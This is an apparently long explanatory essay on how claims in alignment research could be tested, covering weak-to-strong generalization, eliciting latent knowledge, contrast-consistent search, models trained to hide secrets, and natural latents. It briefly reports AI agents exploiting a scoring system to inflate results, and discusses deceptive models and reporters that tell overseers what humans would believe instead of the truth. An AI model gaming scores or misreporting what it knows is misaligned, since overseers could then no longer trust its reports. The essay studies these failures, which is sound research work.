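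Another experiment used artificial sets of labels that were equally accurate but contained different kinds of mistakes. When the mistakes were random, students could largely filter them out. When the supervisor was always wrong about the longest questions, students quickly learned to make the same mistakes. A supervisor's accuracy alone therefore doesn't determine how well its student will do.

These results make the objection strong. Human supervisors won't write their answer beside every question, but a model trained on billions of human sentences may predict it anyway. A more direct test would use people as supervisors and measure how well the student can predict their mistakes. Burns and colleagues suggest having eight- or nine-year-old children supervise a strong model.

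### A challenge for a named method

Someone who believes in weak-to-strong generalization might be making any of three claims:

- A named method recovers a stated fraction of the gap on stated tasks.
- Some method will do so on any task.
- Recovery will persist when no human can check the answers.

A claim about a named method is the easiest to refute. The simplest one, that a student trained directly on weak labels will beat its supervisor, is already false for many corrupted photographs. To test a better method, suppose its designers claim that it achieves a PGR of at least 0.5 on at least half of all yes-or-no language tasks of a specified type. A suitable challenge might work like this:

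1. The designers publish their code, name the two models, and fix every setting or the rule for choosing it.
2. A referee draws 20 tasks at random from the specified type, excluding any that the designers used during development. The supervisor and the ceiling must differ by at least 10 percentage points on each.
3. The referee publishes the questions and the supervisor's labels but keeps the correct labels secret.
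4. The designers run the method once per task and submit one set of predictions.
5. The referee publishes the correct labels and the scores. The claim is refuted if the method reaches 0.5 on five tasks or fewer.

If the claim were true, the chance of five or fewer successes would be at most 2.1 per cent. If the method's true success rate were only 10 per cent, the challenge would refute the claim about 99 per cent of the time.

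The minimum gap is needed because the PGR is unreliable when the gap is small. In one of Jeon and colleagues' tests on medical exam questions, the supervisor scored 25.7 per cent and the ceiling was only 27.6. One method scored a point below the supervisor, which gave a PGR of −0.53. With a 30-point gap, the same shortfall would have given −0.03.

The limit of one submission prevents the tricks that Wen and colleagues' agents used. Wen and colleagues found that a cap on submissions stopped these tricks only if it was very strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. The one-submission limit also prevents a milder problem in the 2023 experiments, where the researchers checked their results against correct labels many times while developing their methods. They had set aside GPT-4 and about half the language tasks to reduce this problem.

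Researchers can check this claim by running the training again. A simple method would need about 60 training runs. With models as small as those Wen and colleagues used, each run takes less than two hours, so the total would be at most 120 hours of computing. But outsiders can't fully repeat the 2023 experiments because, although Burns and colleagues released code, the reward-modelling data and the GPT-4 models were proprietary.

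Refuting a method on one kind of task would not refute other methods, or the same method on other kinds of task. Burns and colleagues describe a safety plan in which developers align a model that can do alignment research, then have it work on aligning stronger models. A refutation would do only limited damage to this plan, because they list weak-to-strong methods as one of several techniques for aligning the first model. But a developer who had chosen the refuted method would need a replacement.

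### Why "some method works" survives every failure

Wen and colleagues' experiment illustrates why failed methods don't refute the claim that some method will work. A week of expert tuning had recovered less than a quarter of the gap, which a sceptic could have cited as evidence against the claim. Five days later, the recovered fraction was 0.97. Even if much of that gain came from exploiting the scoring system, the four earlier failures had revealed little about what other methods could do.

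The claim is also ambiguous. It might mean that for each task, some method works on it. Without further restrictions this is trivially true, since a program with the correct answers built in counts as a method.

The claim might also mean that a single method works on every task, which is false. Suppose a supervisor labels 100 questions. In one task the first ten labels are wrong, and in another the last ten are wrong. The questions and labels are the same in both, and the student has no way to tell which task it has. Any label it corrects in one task would be a new mistake in the other, so if it does better than the supervisor on one task, it must do worse than the supervisor on the other.

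Defenders can reply that real tasks aren't this arbitrary. Burns and colleagues assume that the concepts that matter, such as honesty, are "natural" to the model, which would favor one task over the other. This restriction is reasonable, but they say nobody has a good definition of what makes a concept easy to draw out. Without one, a defender can explain any failure by saying that the concept wasn't natural enough.

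The claim that some method will work on any task therefore cannot be checked as stated. To make it checkable, its defenders would have to say which tasks count as natural before anyone runs the experiment, and set a budget and a deadline for finding the method.

### When nobody has the correct answers

Alignment proposals that rely on weak-to-strong generalization need it to keep working on tasks where no human can check the answers. Nobody can measure the performance gap recovered (PGR) on those tasks, because both the student's score and the ceiling require correct labels. Researchers can test the claim only indirectly, in experiments such as sandwiching, where the experimenters know answers that the supervisors don't.

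To apply the results of such an experiment to the real case, you need the bridging assumption that the conditions on which recovery depends are at least as favourable where nobody can check as in the experiment. The two most important conditions are that the student finds the supervisor's mistakes hard to predict and that it already understands the intended task. The differences that Burns and colleagues list suggest that both conditions could hold less well for a superhuman model with human supervisors.

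Their plan makes further assumptions, which they don't claim are true by default. For example, the model must not be deceptive before training starts, because a deceptive model might answer wrongly even if it understood the task. They also suggest the method may only need to bridge a limited gap between supervisor and student, perhaps equivalent to a 10,000-fold difference in computation.

Researchers can test parts of the bridging assumption. They could make the supervisor's mistakes gradually easier to predict and see how quickly the PGR falls. They could also have people supervise a model on questions whose answers will become known later, such as the results of experiments in progress, and publish the expected PGR in advance. A PGR far below the prediction would count against the assumption. A successful prediction would support the assumption for questions that people can eventually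 answer, but the assumption might still fail for questions they never can.

Charikar and colleagues' misfit measures how far the student's predictions differ from the supervisor's labels, so anyone can calculate it without the correct answers. If a student disagreed with its human supervisors about a tenth of a million-line program, they could measure the disagreement exactly. But it would be evidence of improvement only if the student could represent the correct answers and training had moved it towards them. Otherwise, the student might be rejecting labels that were correct.

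## Could an experiment refute the claim that honest reporting is simpler to learn?

An experiment could refute this claim for a specific training method. Until someone specifies the method, the claim is neither true nor false, because "simpler" has no fixed meaning.

The claim comes from work at the Alignment Research Center on getting a model to report facts it has worked out but its supervisors cannot see. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduces the problem with an imaginary vault.

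### The diamond in the vault

An AI system operates a building full of sensors and machinery to protect a diamond. Its core is a predictor, which takes a possible plan and predicts the video the camera would record if the system carried it out. People rate the predicted videos, and the system searches for plans that would earn a high rating.

Many of these plans are too complicated for people to follow. A plan that lets a thief take the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the camera will get as good a rating as a plan that stops the thief. But to predict the video, the predictor had to work out that the picture would be there, so in some sense it contains that information. Christiano and colleagues want a way to extract it.

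They add a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Developers train the reporter on cases so simple that people are sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would get a perfect score:

- A direct translator finds where the predictor represents the diamond's location and puts that into words.
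- A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

The translator and the simulator give the same answers throughout training, because people judge those cases correctly. When a picture hides an empty pedestal, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the simulator answers that it is still there.

Mistakes in the training answers further favor the simulator, since only it reproduces them. With 100,000 training questions and one mistake per thousand, 100 answers count against the translator. Christiano and colleagues mention that a billion questions might require an error rate of one in a billion.

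*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* argues that better data helps but isn't enough. Someone could operate the vault by hand, tamper with the camera in ways that fool other people, and label those cases correctly. Training on these cases penalises a reporter that imitates a casual observer, but not one that imitates an ideally careful observer. The careful observer checks for every trick a person could think of, yet still misses a trick that relies on physics no human understands. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but the predictor may learn some things far more easily than any assistant can explain them. So training has to favour the translator for some reason other than its score.

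### One side builds, the other breaks

Christiano and colleagues look for such a reason by playing a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker describes a possible world where it fails. The description includes how the predictor works, how people reason, and which bad reporter the training would produce. The builder may reply that this world is inconsistent or implausible, but the breaker does not have to show that it is likely.

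The builder's natural first proposal is to penalise complexity in the reporter. A human simulator must contain a whole model of how people reason, while a translator is more like a dictionary with an entry for each human concept. If the reporter answers only one question, the dictionary might need only one entry.

The breaker replies that the entries can be very long. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The people in their example see only the number of live cells in each large block, and they recognize five kinds of object by their behavior. The predictor tracks individual cells. A human rule such as "this kind moves diagonally at speed 1" stays about the same length however many cells the object has, but the translator has to store the exact pattern. If each pattern filled a square of 100 by 100 cells, the five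 entries could take up to 50,000 bits. Once the patterns are large enough, imitating the people takes fewer bits than translating.

The builder can penalise computing time instead. The predictor has already computed the difficult part, so a translator might just look up the result, while a simulator has to work out what a human would conclude from the video. But if the training cases are easy to reason about, the simulator's computing time stays fixed while the translator's grows with the size of the predictor. In a predictor with ten trillion variables, even a lookup could take a long time. Christiano and colleagues consider this reply weaker than the others, because a well-chosen set of hard training questions might still give the translator the advantage.

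A related penalty uses the order in which the predictor works things out. The simulator needs the finished video, while the translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out what happens to the diamond. The breaker describes a robber who first rigs the camera to show the diamond for ever, and will steal it only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the theft may or may not happen. A reporter that says the diamond is safe as soon as the predictor has established that "the diamond is safe or people will think so" can therefore answer before the translator, and it is wrong whenever the theft goes ahead.

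Consistency checks compare answers across many cases. Suppose some plans include a harmless-looking step, such as repeatedly reading the same memory location, that corrupts the camera 49 per cent of the time. The vault's defences succeed 1 per cent of the time. The predictor has learned this, but people think the step does nothing. The diamond will look safe in about half of these cases, and people will find tampering and a successful defence equally good explanations.

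A human simulator will therefore put the chance of each at about 25 per cent and almost never report both together, although independent events with those probabilities would coincide about 6 per cent of the time. A direct translator will report 49 per cent and 1 per cent, with as much overlap as chance would produce. A reviewer could penalise reporters whose answers coincide too rarely. The breaker answers that a bad reporter could learn to anticipate such checks and adjust its answers, and that the added complexity would depend mainly on how complicated human reasoning is. With a large enough predictor, this would still be simpler than translating. Christiano and colleagues admit that this argument is far from conclusive.

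The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a page about a contest for solutions, includes a proposal to reward reporters that are sensitive to what is really happening. In one world the diamond is safe, and in another a thief has taken it and hacked the camera, but the videos are identical. A human simulator must give the same answer in both worlds, so the proposal rewards reporters that answer differently. However, a reporter could earn that reward without answering correctly, by reacting to any hidden difference between the worlds.

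These counterexamples all refute claims that a given penalty selects the translator whatever the predictor is like, but none shows that training a present-day model would produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues accept this because they want a method that keeps working however far developers scale up their models. Someone supervising a single model can better use the counterexamples to decide what to measure, such as whether translation becomes harder to learn as predictors grow.

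### Simpler in which language?

The two rules from earlier, y = x and y = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), agree at x = 1, 2 and 3, and the first looks simpler. But suppose a colleague records w = (x − 2)³ + 2 instead of x. Multiplying this out gives the right-hand side of the second rule, so for her the second rule is y = w, and the first is y = 2 + ∛(w − 2).

Mathematicians can measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that does a job. Switching to another programming language changes this length by at most a fixed amount, because you can always include a program that converts one language into the other. The fixed amount hardly matters for very long programs, but it could easily exceed the difference between two reporters. Suppose a translator takes 30,000 bits in some language and a simulator takes 40,000. In a language with a built-in command for "what would a person conclude?",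 the simulator might take only a few hundred bits, which could make it the shorter of the two.

A predictor trained on human writing comes close to being such a language. It has learned a great deal about what people would say, and a reporter attached to it can reuse what it has learned. Christiano and colleagues think this is almost inevitable if the predictor and the reporter train together. (They still concentrate on simulators that model people from scratch, which they expect to be the harder problem.)

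Training doesn't search for the shortest program in any language, either. Anyone who says that honest reporting is simpler has to say for which network, data and training procedure. They can then drop the word "simpler" and predict that this training process will produce direct translators, which an experiment can test.

### Does every model that knows something have a reporter?

One claim is that for every model that knows a fact, there is a reporter that reports that fact. This claim has the same quantifiers as the knowledge-of-exponent assumption, with the reporter in place of the extractor. To refute it, a critic would have to find a model that knows a fact and show that every possible reporter fails to report it, so finding a hundred reporters that fail would not be enough.

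The claim also implies very little. For a single yes-or-no question, one of two trivial programs is right: the one that always prints "yes" or the one that always prints "no". Even if we require the reporter to be right about many cases, one might exist that nobody can find.

Christiano and colleagues ask for more than this. They want one training strategy that produces a good reporter for every predictor and needs only a little more computation than training the predictor alone. In the logical form of this claim, "there is a strategy" comes before "for every predictor". A single predictor on which a proposed strategy fails is enough to refute that strategy, which is why the breaker can win rounds of the game. But the claim that some such strategy exists is as hard to refute as the claim that some method of weak-to-strong generalization works.

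The parallel with extractors fails in several ways. For example, if an extractor returns an exponent c, anyone can check it by raising g to that power, but nobody has a comparable check for the answer "the diamond is gone".

When a program outputs a valid pair, cryptographers also have an outward sign that it ought to know something. They can then define "knowing" as the existence of an extractor, and the assumption is still a substantial claim. Trained models have no such agreed sign. Christiano and colleagues offer only informal ones, such as that something inside the predictor tracks the diamond and helps it predict correctly, and they leave the final decision to human judgement. If we defined a model's knowledge as whatever some reporter can report, the claim would be true by definition.

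This makes it harder to refute the claim the way Bellare and Palacio refuted KEA2, by showing that any extractor would have to compute discrete logarithms. A similar counterexample would be a predictor that holds the diamond's location only in encrypted form, so that any reporter would have to break the cipher. But a defender could reply that such a predictor doesn't know where the diamond is, and nobody could settle the argument without a definition of "know".

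A knowledge assumption covers every efficient program, including malicious ones, but a safety proposal needs reporters only for the models that training produces. A contrived model without a reporter would therefore do little to undermine the proposal.

### Looking for truth without labels

If people can't label the hard cases, a method that needs no labels might still find a model's latent knowledge. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS) for this purpose. CCS trains a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's activations, which are the numbers the network calculates between input and output.

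CCS turns each question into a pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The probe estimates the probability that each version is true, and training reduces the sum of two penalties. One is the squared difference between the first probability and one minus the second, because the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. The other is the square of the smaller probability, which discourages the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. If the probe outputs 0.9 and 0.2, the penalties are 0.01 and 0.04. The argument for CCS was that truth has this consistency and that few other features inside a language model are likely to share it.

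Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the penalties can't single out truth. A probe can track any yes-or-no property of questions, such as whether the question has an odd number of letters. When the question has the property, the probe outputs 1 for the "Yes" version and 0 for the "No" version, and when it doesn't, the reverse. Both penalties are then exactly zero, so a detector of odd letter counts fits as well as a perfect detector of truth. A second theorem shows how to convert any probe into one that has the same total penalty but sorts questions by any chosen property.

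The theorems do not show whether training would find such a probe, or whether a simple probe could even express it. Farquhar and colleagues say that depends on inductive bias, so they tested CCS and two simpler methods on language models with up to 70 billion parameters. One of the simpler methods looks for the largest variation in the activations, and the other looks for clusters.

In one experiment, the methods had to sort film reviews into positive and negative. Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 per cent, no better than guessing. The simpler methods detected the added word instead, as did many of the 50 CCS probes, some of them perfectly. The probes differed only in their random starting values.

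The next experiments come closer to a human simulator. When each prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion rather than the review's real tone. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may only have detected whether two words in the prompt matched. In a subtler version, the task was to identify a text's topic, and the examples in the prompt showed that Alice always answers wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave her wrong answers about companies, while doing fairly well on other topics. The simpler methods mostly gave the right answers about companies.

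These results refute the idea that consistency alone identifies what a model knows. They also show that one training process can find different rules in different runs. The theorems still hold, but the largest model in the experiments, Chinchilla, dates from 2022, and the failure rates may be quite different for current models.

### Alice, Bob and the planted error

Results are better when the probe learns from trusted answers. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) gave eight language models extra training on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions separately, producing 96 models. Each one learned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make a particular mistake when the prompt mentioned Bob. In the arithmetic set, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, such as 25 + 31 = 66.

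Mallen and colleagues then trained probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. On Alice's questions, "is this true?" and "is this what the model will answer?" have the same answers, so a probe could learn either rule. On Bob's questions the answers differ, so the experiment tests which rule a probe learns when both fit its training data equally well.

The probes usually preferred the truth. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1, the best method averaged 0.79. The floor, a probe that learned Bob's answers, scored 0.53, and the ceiling was 0.87, so the method recovered about 75 per cent of the gap. It recovered 89 per cent when the test questions were no harder than the training ones. Success varied by subject, from 40 per cent on science questions to 92 per cent on whether a review is favourable. (Two sets gave unreliable figures because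 the floor and the ceiling were close together.)

The results depended heavily on which layer a probe read. Probes in the middle of the network tended to follow the truth, while those near the end sometimes followed what the model was about to output. CCS recovered 54 per cent of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15 per cent when trained on all the questions, which is how its designers intended it to be trained.

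This is evidence for one version of the conjecture. With these models, these mistakes and a simple probe on a middle layer, the truth is usually the easier rule to learn. The result is hard to extend partly because the models are old and small by current standards, with at most 12 billion parameters, but more because the experimenters planted the errors themselves.

### Why a planted secret may be too easy to find

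Later experiments also rely on planting secrets in models. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) presents three families of models trained to conceal something when asked directly. The secret is a word such as "gold" in the first family, an encoded instruction that the model follows in the second, and the user's gender in the third. Because the experimenters chose the secrets, they can tell whether an attempt to uncover one has succeeded.

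However, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that if a model's secret is easy to elicit, eliciting it is only weak evidence that the same method would work on a more capable model.

Planted secrets and errors differ in at least three ways from knowledge that a model acquires in training. One is that the planting is usually brief. Bob's mistakes came from a small adjustment to a finished model, which may have left its older representation of the truth almost unchanged. Mallen and colleagues found some sign of this. When the extra training changed all of a model's weights instead, the share of the gap that their best method recovered fell from 76 to 69 per cent.

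The secret is also something people can already put into words, because a person chose it. Christiano and colleagues worry most about predictors whose concepts don't match human ones, whereas "gold" is a human concept.

The rival rule also differs, because Bob's mistakes were new to the model, while a model trained on human writing has already had practice predicting what people believe.

### A simulated vault

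A better experiment would let a model acquire its knowledge by making predictions, while the experimenters keep a record of the truth. They could write a computer simulation of the vault, with thieves, cameras and pictures that hide the pedestal, and have it log where the diamond is at every moment. The test could then go like this:

1. Train a predictor on plans and videos, without the log. In some of the videos, the picture tears later on and shows what is behind it. The predictor then has a reason to keep track of the diamond.
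2. Have people watch videos and say whether the diamond is still there. Keep only the cases in which they are confident, and leave out every theft that the camera misses. Use the log to confirm that they are wrong in fewer than one case in a thousand.
3. Train a reporter on these answers. Repeat the whole process 20 times from fresh random starts, with the network's design, any penalties and the length of training fixed in advance.
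4. Test each reporter on 1,000 hidden thefts and 1,000 videos in which the diamond really is safe. The safe videos catch a reporter that always answers "gone".
5. As a control, train a separate reporter on hidden thefts with the correct answers from the log. If it can't reach 95 per cent on new cases, the information may not be there to report, and the run doesn't count.

The claim under test might be that at least 90 per cent of runs produce a reporter that is right about at least 90 per cent of each kind of video. Suppose all 20 runs pass the control, and both sides agree to count the claim as refuted if six or more reporters fall short. If the claim were true, six or more would fall short at most 1.1 per cent of the time. If only half of all runs produced reporters this accurate, the experiment would refute the claim about 98 per cent of the time.

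Refuting the claim wouldn't require the experimenters to know what the failed reporters had learned, but they could find out by comparing the reporters' mistakes with those of people who watch the same videos. If a reporter is wrong in exactly the same cases as the people, it is probably a human simulator.

The same simulation could give "simpler" a definite meaning. The experimenters would take a mixture of hidden thefts, obvious thefts and quiet days, and train some fresh reporters on the log's answers and others on the answers people give. They would then count how many examples each group needs to reach 95 per cent accuracy. If the log's answers took 2,000 examples and the human answers took 300, imitating people would be simpler for this training process, by this measure. If the process still produced translators in the main test, that would show that this measure of simplicity doesn't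 predict what training finds.

A weakness of the control is that a reporter with the correct answers might compute the diamond's location from the plan, even if the predictor never did. Restricting the reporter to a very simple probe makes this less likely, but it also rules out translators that need a longer dictionary. The torn pictures help because a predictor that forecasts them correctly must track the diamond in some form.

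### Which versions can anyone check?

| Version of the claim | Grade | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The CCS penalties are lowest only for what the model knows | Cheaply checkable | False, by a short proof |
| A named penalty selects the translator for every possible predictor | Cheaply checkable, if both sides agree on what the predictor knows | Christiano and colleagues give counterexamples to several, some firmer than others |
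| A named process usually produces translators in the simulated vault | Checkable by rerunning | Untested in this form; the quirky models give some support to a similar claim |
| The same process does so when nobody can check the answers | Checkable only by proxy | Depends on how far the simulation resembles the real case |
| Honest reporting is simpler to learn | Not checkable as stated | Names no language or training process |
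| Every model that knows a fact has a reporter for it | Not checkable as stated | Has no agreed definition of "knows" |

Safety depends on the versions in the lower half of the table. To extend results from the simulated vault to a real one, you have to assume that translation doesn't become much harder, relative to imitation, as models grow. Experimenters could test part of this assumption by training larger and larger predictors on the same simulation and plotting how many examples each rule takes to learn. If the number for translation rose steeply while the number for imitation stayed flat, they would have evidence for the breaker's original reply about complexity, and could see roughly where the lines cross. But the people who write a simulation understand everything in it, so even the largest of these predictors would never need a concept that those people lack.

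If a process failed in the simulated vault, a developer who had intended to use that reporter to approve or reject plans would have to give it up. Other penalties and other kinds of reporter might still work. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that some strategy succeeds even in the worst case at about 50 per cent. Some approaches need no reporter. Mechanistic anomaly detection, for example, tries to flag outputs that a model produces for unusual reasons.

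## Could an experiment refute the natural abstraction hypothesis?

A direct translator needs a shorter dictionary the more closely a model's concepts match ours. The alignment researcher John Wentworth has conjectured that they will match closely, because the world makes some concepts more likely to form than others. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), he called this an empirical claim but thought that nobody yet had the tools to test it. An experiment could now refute a carefully worded version, but the usual wording lets defenders explain away too many contrary results.

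### Three claims under one name

Wentworth's hypothesis combines three claims:

- For most physical systems, a short summary contains all the information that matters far away. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but to predict how hard it pushes on a piston you need only a few numbers, such as its temperature.
- A wide variety of learners arrive at approximately the same summaries.
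- These summaries are the concepts people use, such as "tree" or "temperature".

The first claim alone would do little for alignment. It implies that there are good summaries to look for inside a model, but different models might use different ones. If the second is also true, researchers who work out how one model represents something can expect other models to represent it similarly. The third would help most, because developers could then expect a model to have a concept of a diamond that they could locate and refer to. If only the first two hold, AI systems might share concepts with one another but not with humans.

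Even all three together might not cover human values. Wentworth once estimated a probability of about 70 per cent that the hypothesis is true and that the things people care about are natural abstractions. He later raised this to at least 85 per cent, but he is less sure that values themselves are natural abstractions.

The wording of the hypothesis also varies. In the 2021 wording, the summaries are "exactly" the concepts people typically use. In a set of slides, Wentworth claims this only for "most human concepts", and adds that we can choose how to divide the world into chunks so that their summaries are short. So if one division gives long summaries, a defender can look for another.

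### What makes a latent natural

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give the idea a mathematical form. A latent is a quantity that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell call a latent natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once you know the latent, the parts of the system are independent, so one part tells you nothing more about another.
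- Redundancy: you can recover the latent from any one part.

Suppose a coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, and you flip it 500 times, then another 500. The two sets of flips are the parts, and the coin's bias is the latent. If you know that the bias is 0.7, seeing 360 heads in the first set doesn't change your forecast for the second, so the bias mediates between the sets. You can also estimate the bias from either set alone with a standard error of about 0.02, which is √(0.7 × 0.3/500), so the bias is approximately redundant.

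Other summaries of the flips meet only one condition. The exact number of heads in the first set mediates, but you can't recover it from the second set. You can usually tell from either set whether the coin favours heads, but this doesn't mediate, because coins with biases of 0.6 and 0.9 both favour heads but behave quite differently.

Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin flip. The redundancy error is the uncertainty about the latent that remains after you see one part. The mediation error is the information that the parts still give about each other once you know the latent.

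No finite number of flips determines the bias exactly, so you have to round it. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the bias rounded to the nearest tenth contains about 3.4 bits. With sets of 500 flips, the error on each condition is roughly half a bit. Coarser rounding makes the bias easier to recover but leaves the sets more dependent on each other. The definition doesn't specify whether half a bit is small enough.

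How you divide the data into parts also matters. You can learn very little about the bias from a single flip, so redundancy fails badly if you treat the 1,000 flips as 1,000 separate parts. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observations into large chunks for this reason. They also acknowledge that some systems have no natural latent.

### When two agents can translate

Their main theorem concerns two agents, also called Alice and Bob, who each use latents to explain the same observations. It has three assumptions:

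- Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world.
- They divide the world into those parts in the same way.
- Each agent's latent mediates between the parts.

The theorem is that Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

The argument is short when there are no errors. Because Bob's latent mediates, it must contain everything the two parts have in common. If Alice can recover her latent from either part, it is something they have in common, so Bob's latent determines it. Conversely, suppose that any mediating latent Bob might choose determines Alice's latent. Bob could choose a complete copy of either part, since each mediates trivially, so Alice must be able to recover her latent from either part alone, which is the redundancy condition.

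When the mediation and redundancy conditions hold only approximately, the uncertainty about Alice's latent given Bob's is at most the mediation error of his latent plus twice the redundancy error of hers. Wentworth and Lorell apply this bound to two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin with unknown bias. You can tell from one batch which side came up more often in the other, with an average error of 0.058 bits. Anyone who knows the bias can therefore tell the same thing with an error of at most about 0.12 bits.

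Much depends on the assumption that the agents make the same predictions. Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, had already found that approximate agreement isn't enough. For example, Alice and Bob could have different beliefs about two files of a million random bits each. Alice thinks the files are unrelated. Bob thinks the second is a copy of the first, except for a one in 2⁵⁰ chance that they are unrelated.

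Alice has nothing to explain, so her natural latent is empty. Bob's is the whole million-bit file, with an error of about a billionth of a bit. Their latents have nothing in common, yet if the files are unrelated, Bob's forecast is at most 50 bits worse than Alice's, out of two million. If the files match, Alice's forecast is about a million bits worse than Bob's. An experiment that compared two models only on unrelated files could easily miss the difference.

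Like a knowledge assumption, the theorem states that something exists without giving a way to find it. The function from Bob's latent to Alice's might be hard to compute, and the theorem does not locate either latent inside a neural network.

### Two bounties and a withdrawn proof

In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof of a conjecture about two definitions of redundancy. Under the stricter, "deterministic" definition, given above, any one part determines the latent. Under the looser, "stochastic" definition, one part may leave the latent uncertain, but the other parts add no information about it.

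In an example that a commenter suggested and Wentworth approved, your mirror fogs up and you get goose pimples on a cold morning. If both happen below about the same temperature, temperature is a stochastic latent, because you can learn everything about it from the mirror that you could from your skin, but not the exact reading. "Cold enough for fog" is a deterministic latent, because you can tell whether it's true from either the mirror or your skin. The conjecture was that whenever a good stochastic latent exists, so does a deterministic one that is nearly as good.

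In August 2025 they claimed their own bounty with *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists". The proof relied on a lemma from *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. According to the lemma, replacing a latent with a random draw based on only one of the parts multiplies the redundancy error by at most nine.

Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood spent about 20 hours studying the proof, hoping to improve the bound, and found a counterexample to the lemma. The error could grow more than tenfold, and further work with Lorell showed that it could grow without limit. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar counterexamples in their own computer searches and attributed them to rounding errors. Gillen had assumed the same and spent a full day looking for the fault in his code. Once convinced, Wentworth and Lorell thought it more than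 80 per cent likely that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory.

They were too pessimistic. At the end of October, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Lorell, 2025) proved a version of the lemma with a different measure of error. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Harwood and Gillen (2026) then searched for counterexamples to the conjecture itself. The worst case they found had a deterministic error about 1.82 times the stochastic one, so they thought the conjecture was probably true.

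In August 2026 Lorell published a new proof after about a month's work with AI models. He wrote it in Lean, so a computer can check it, and considers it too ugly to put into prose. Another researcher, who had independently written a formal statement of the conjecture before the proof appeared, confirmed that the proof also establishes that version.

The new proof bounds the total deterministic error by 1,771 times the total stochastic error. This bound is hardly usable, since a stochastic error of a thousandth of a bit would allow a deterministic error of almost 1.8 bits. Contributors have since reduced the factor to 96, and an example shows that it can't go below 1.948.

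A stronger version of the conjecture, in which the mediation error isn't allowed to rise at all, is false. A commenter's AI model found a counterexample with two bits that usually match. The stochastic latent reveals the first bit one time in a thousand and is otherwise blank, which lowers the mediation error slightly and adds almost no redundancy error. A deterministic latent can't reveal a bit only occasionally, so it has to reveal something every time to get a mediation error at least as low. Its redundancy error is then at least a thousand times as large.

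The second bounty, from May 2025, is for proving that there is always a "maximal" latent containing nearly everything that any other redundant latent contains. It still seems to be open. One commenter sketched a counterexample to the exact statement, without a full proof, using a huge number of independent systems in which the shared information can't be cleanly separated from the rest. A latent for any one system stays within the permitted error, but the errors add up to far more than is permitted when a latent covers all the systems.

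The long uncertainty over the first conjecture had little bearing on whether different learners share the concept of a tree. If the conjecture had been false, Wentworth and Lorell would have needed the clumsier stochastic theory, but the structure of the world might still have led different learners to some of the same concepts.

### Objections from Chan, Lang and Jenner

Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, separate the hypothesis that many systems learn similar abstractions from Wentworth's particular mathematical description of those abstractions. This matters for refutation, because the description could be wrong and the hypothesis still true. They also formalized several of his proofs and raised objections, some of which he accepted:

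- The theory didn't address how a system represents its abstractions. Wentworth agreed, and said this had become his main project.
- The theorems held only in infinite limits, whereas real systems are finite. He agreed with this too, and later admitted that the finite case had turned out harder than he expected. (The natural latents theorem, with its errors in bits, is partly an answer to this objection.)
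- Some important claims lacked theoretical support. Wentworth conceded that in one place he had been overexcited and claimed too much.
- The definitions depend on which variables you use to describe the world. Here Wentworth disagreed. He argued that physics supplies a preferred description because causes act locally, so it makes no sense to use variables that mix distant patches of space.

One critic replied that physicists often describe a group of particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it, so each quantity depends on every particle. This seems a fair point, and nobody has shown that natural latents still exist under every description a physicist might reasonably choose.

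They were most worried that nobody had carried out a major test of the hypothesis almost two years after Wentworth announced a project to test it. He answered that he had run some simple checks on networks that classify handwritten digits, and that he was trying to reach the right theory quickly rather than produce results that would convince others. He also argued that the details he was still working out were the ones where it was hardest to tell whether an experiment measured the right thing. This is a reasonable way to do exploratory research, but it leaves outsiders with little to check.

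### Do trained networks converge?

Most of the experimental evidence comes from researchers who were not testing Wentworth's theory. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they called the Platonic representation hypothesis. Wentworth and Lorell cite this work as a sign that different networks learn largely similar representations.

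Huh and colleagues compared language models with vision models on about a thousand captioned pictures. For each picture, they found the ten others that the vision model represented most similarly and the ten whose captions the language model represented most similarly, then counted how many pictures were in both sets. More capable language models tended to overlap more with the vision models, but the highest score was about 0.16, where 1 would be perfect agreement and chance would give about 0.01. Even the best-matched pair shared only one or two neighbours out of ten on average, which is much more than chance but a long way from having the same concepts. They left open whether the remaining mismatch was noise or real disagreement.

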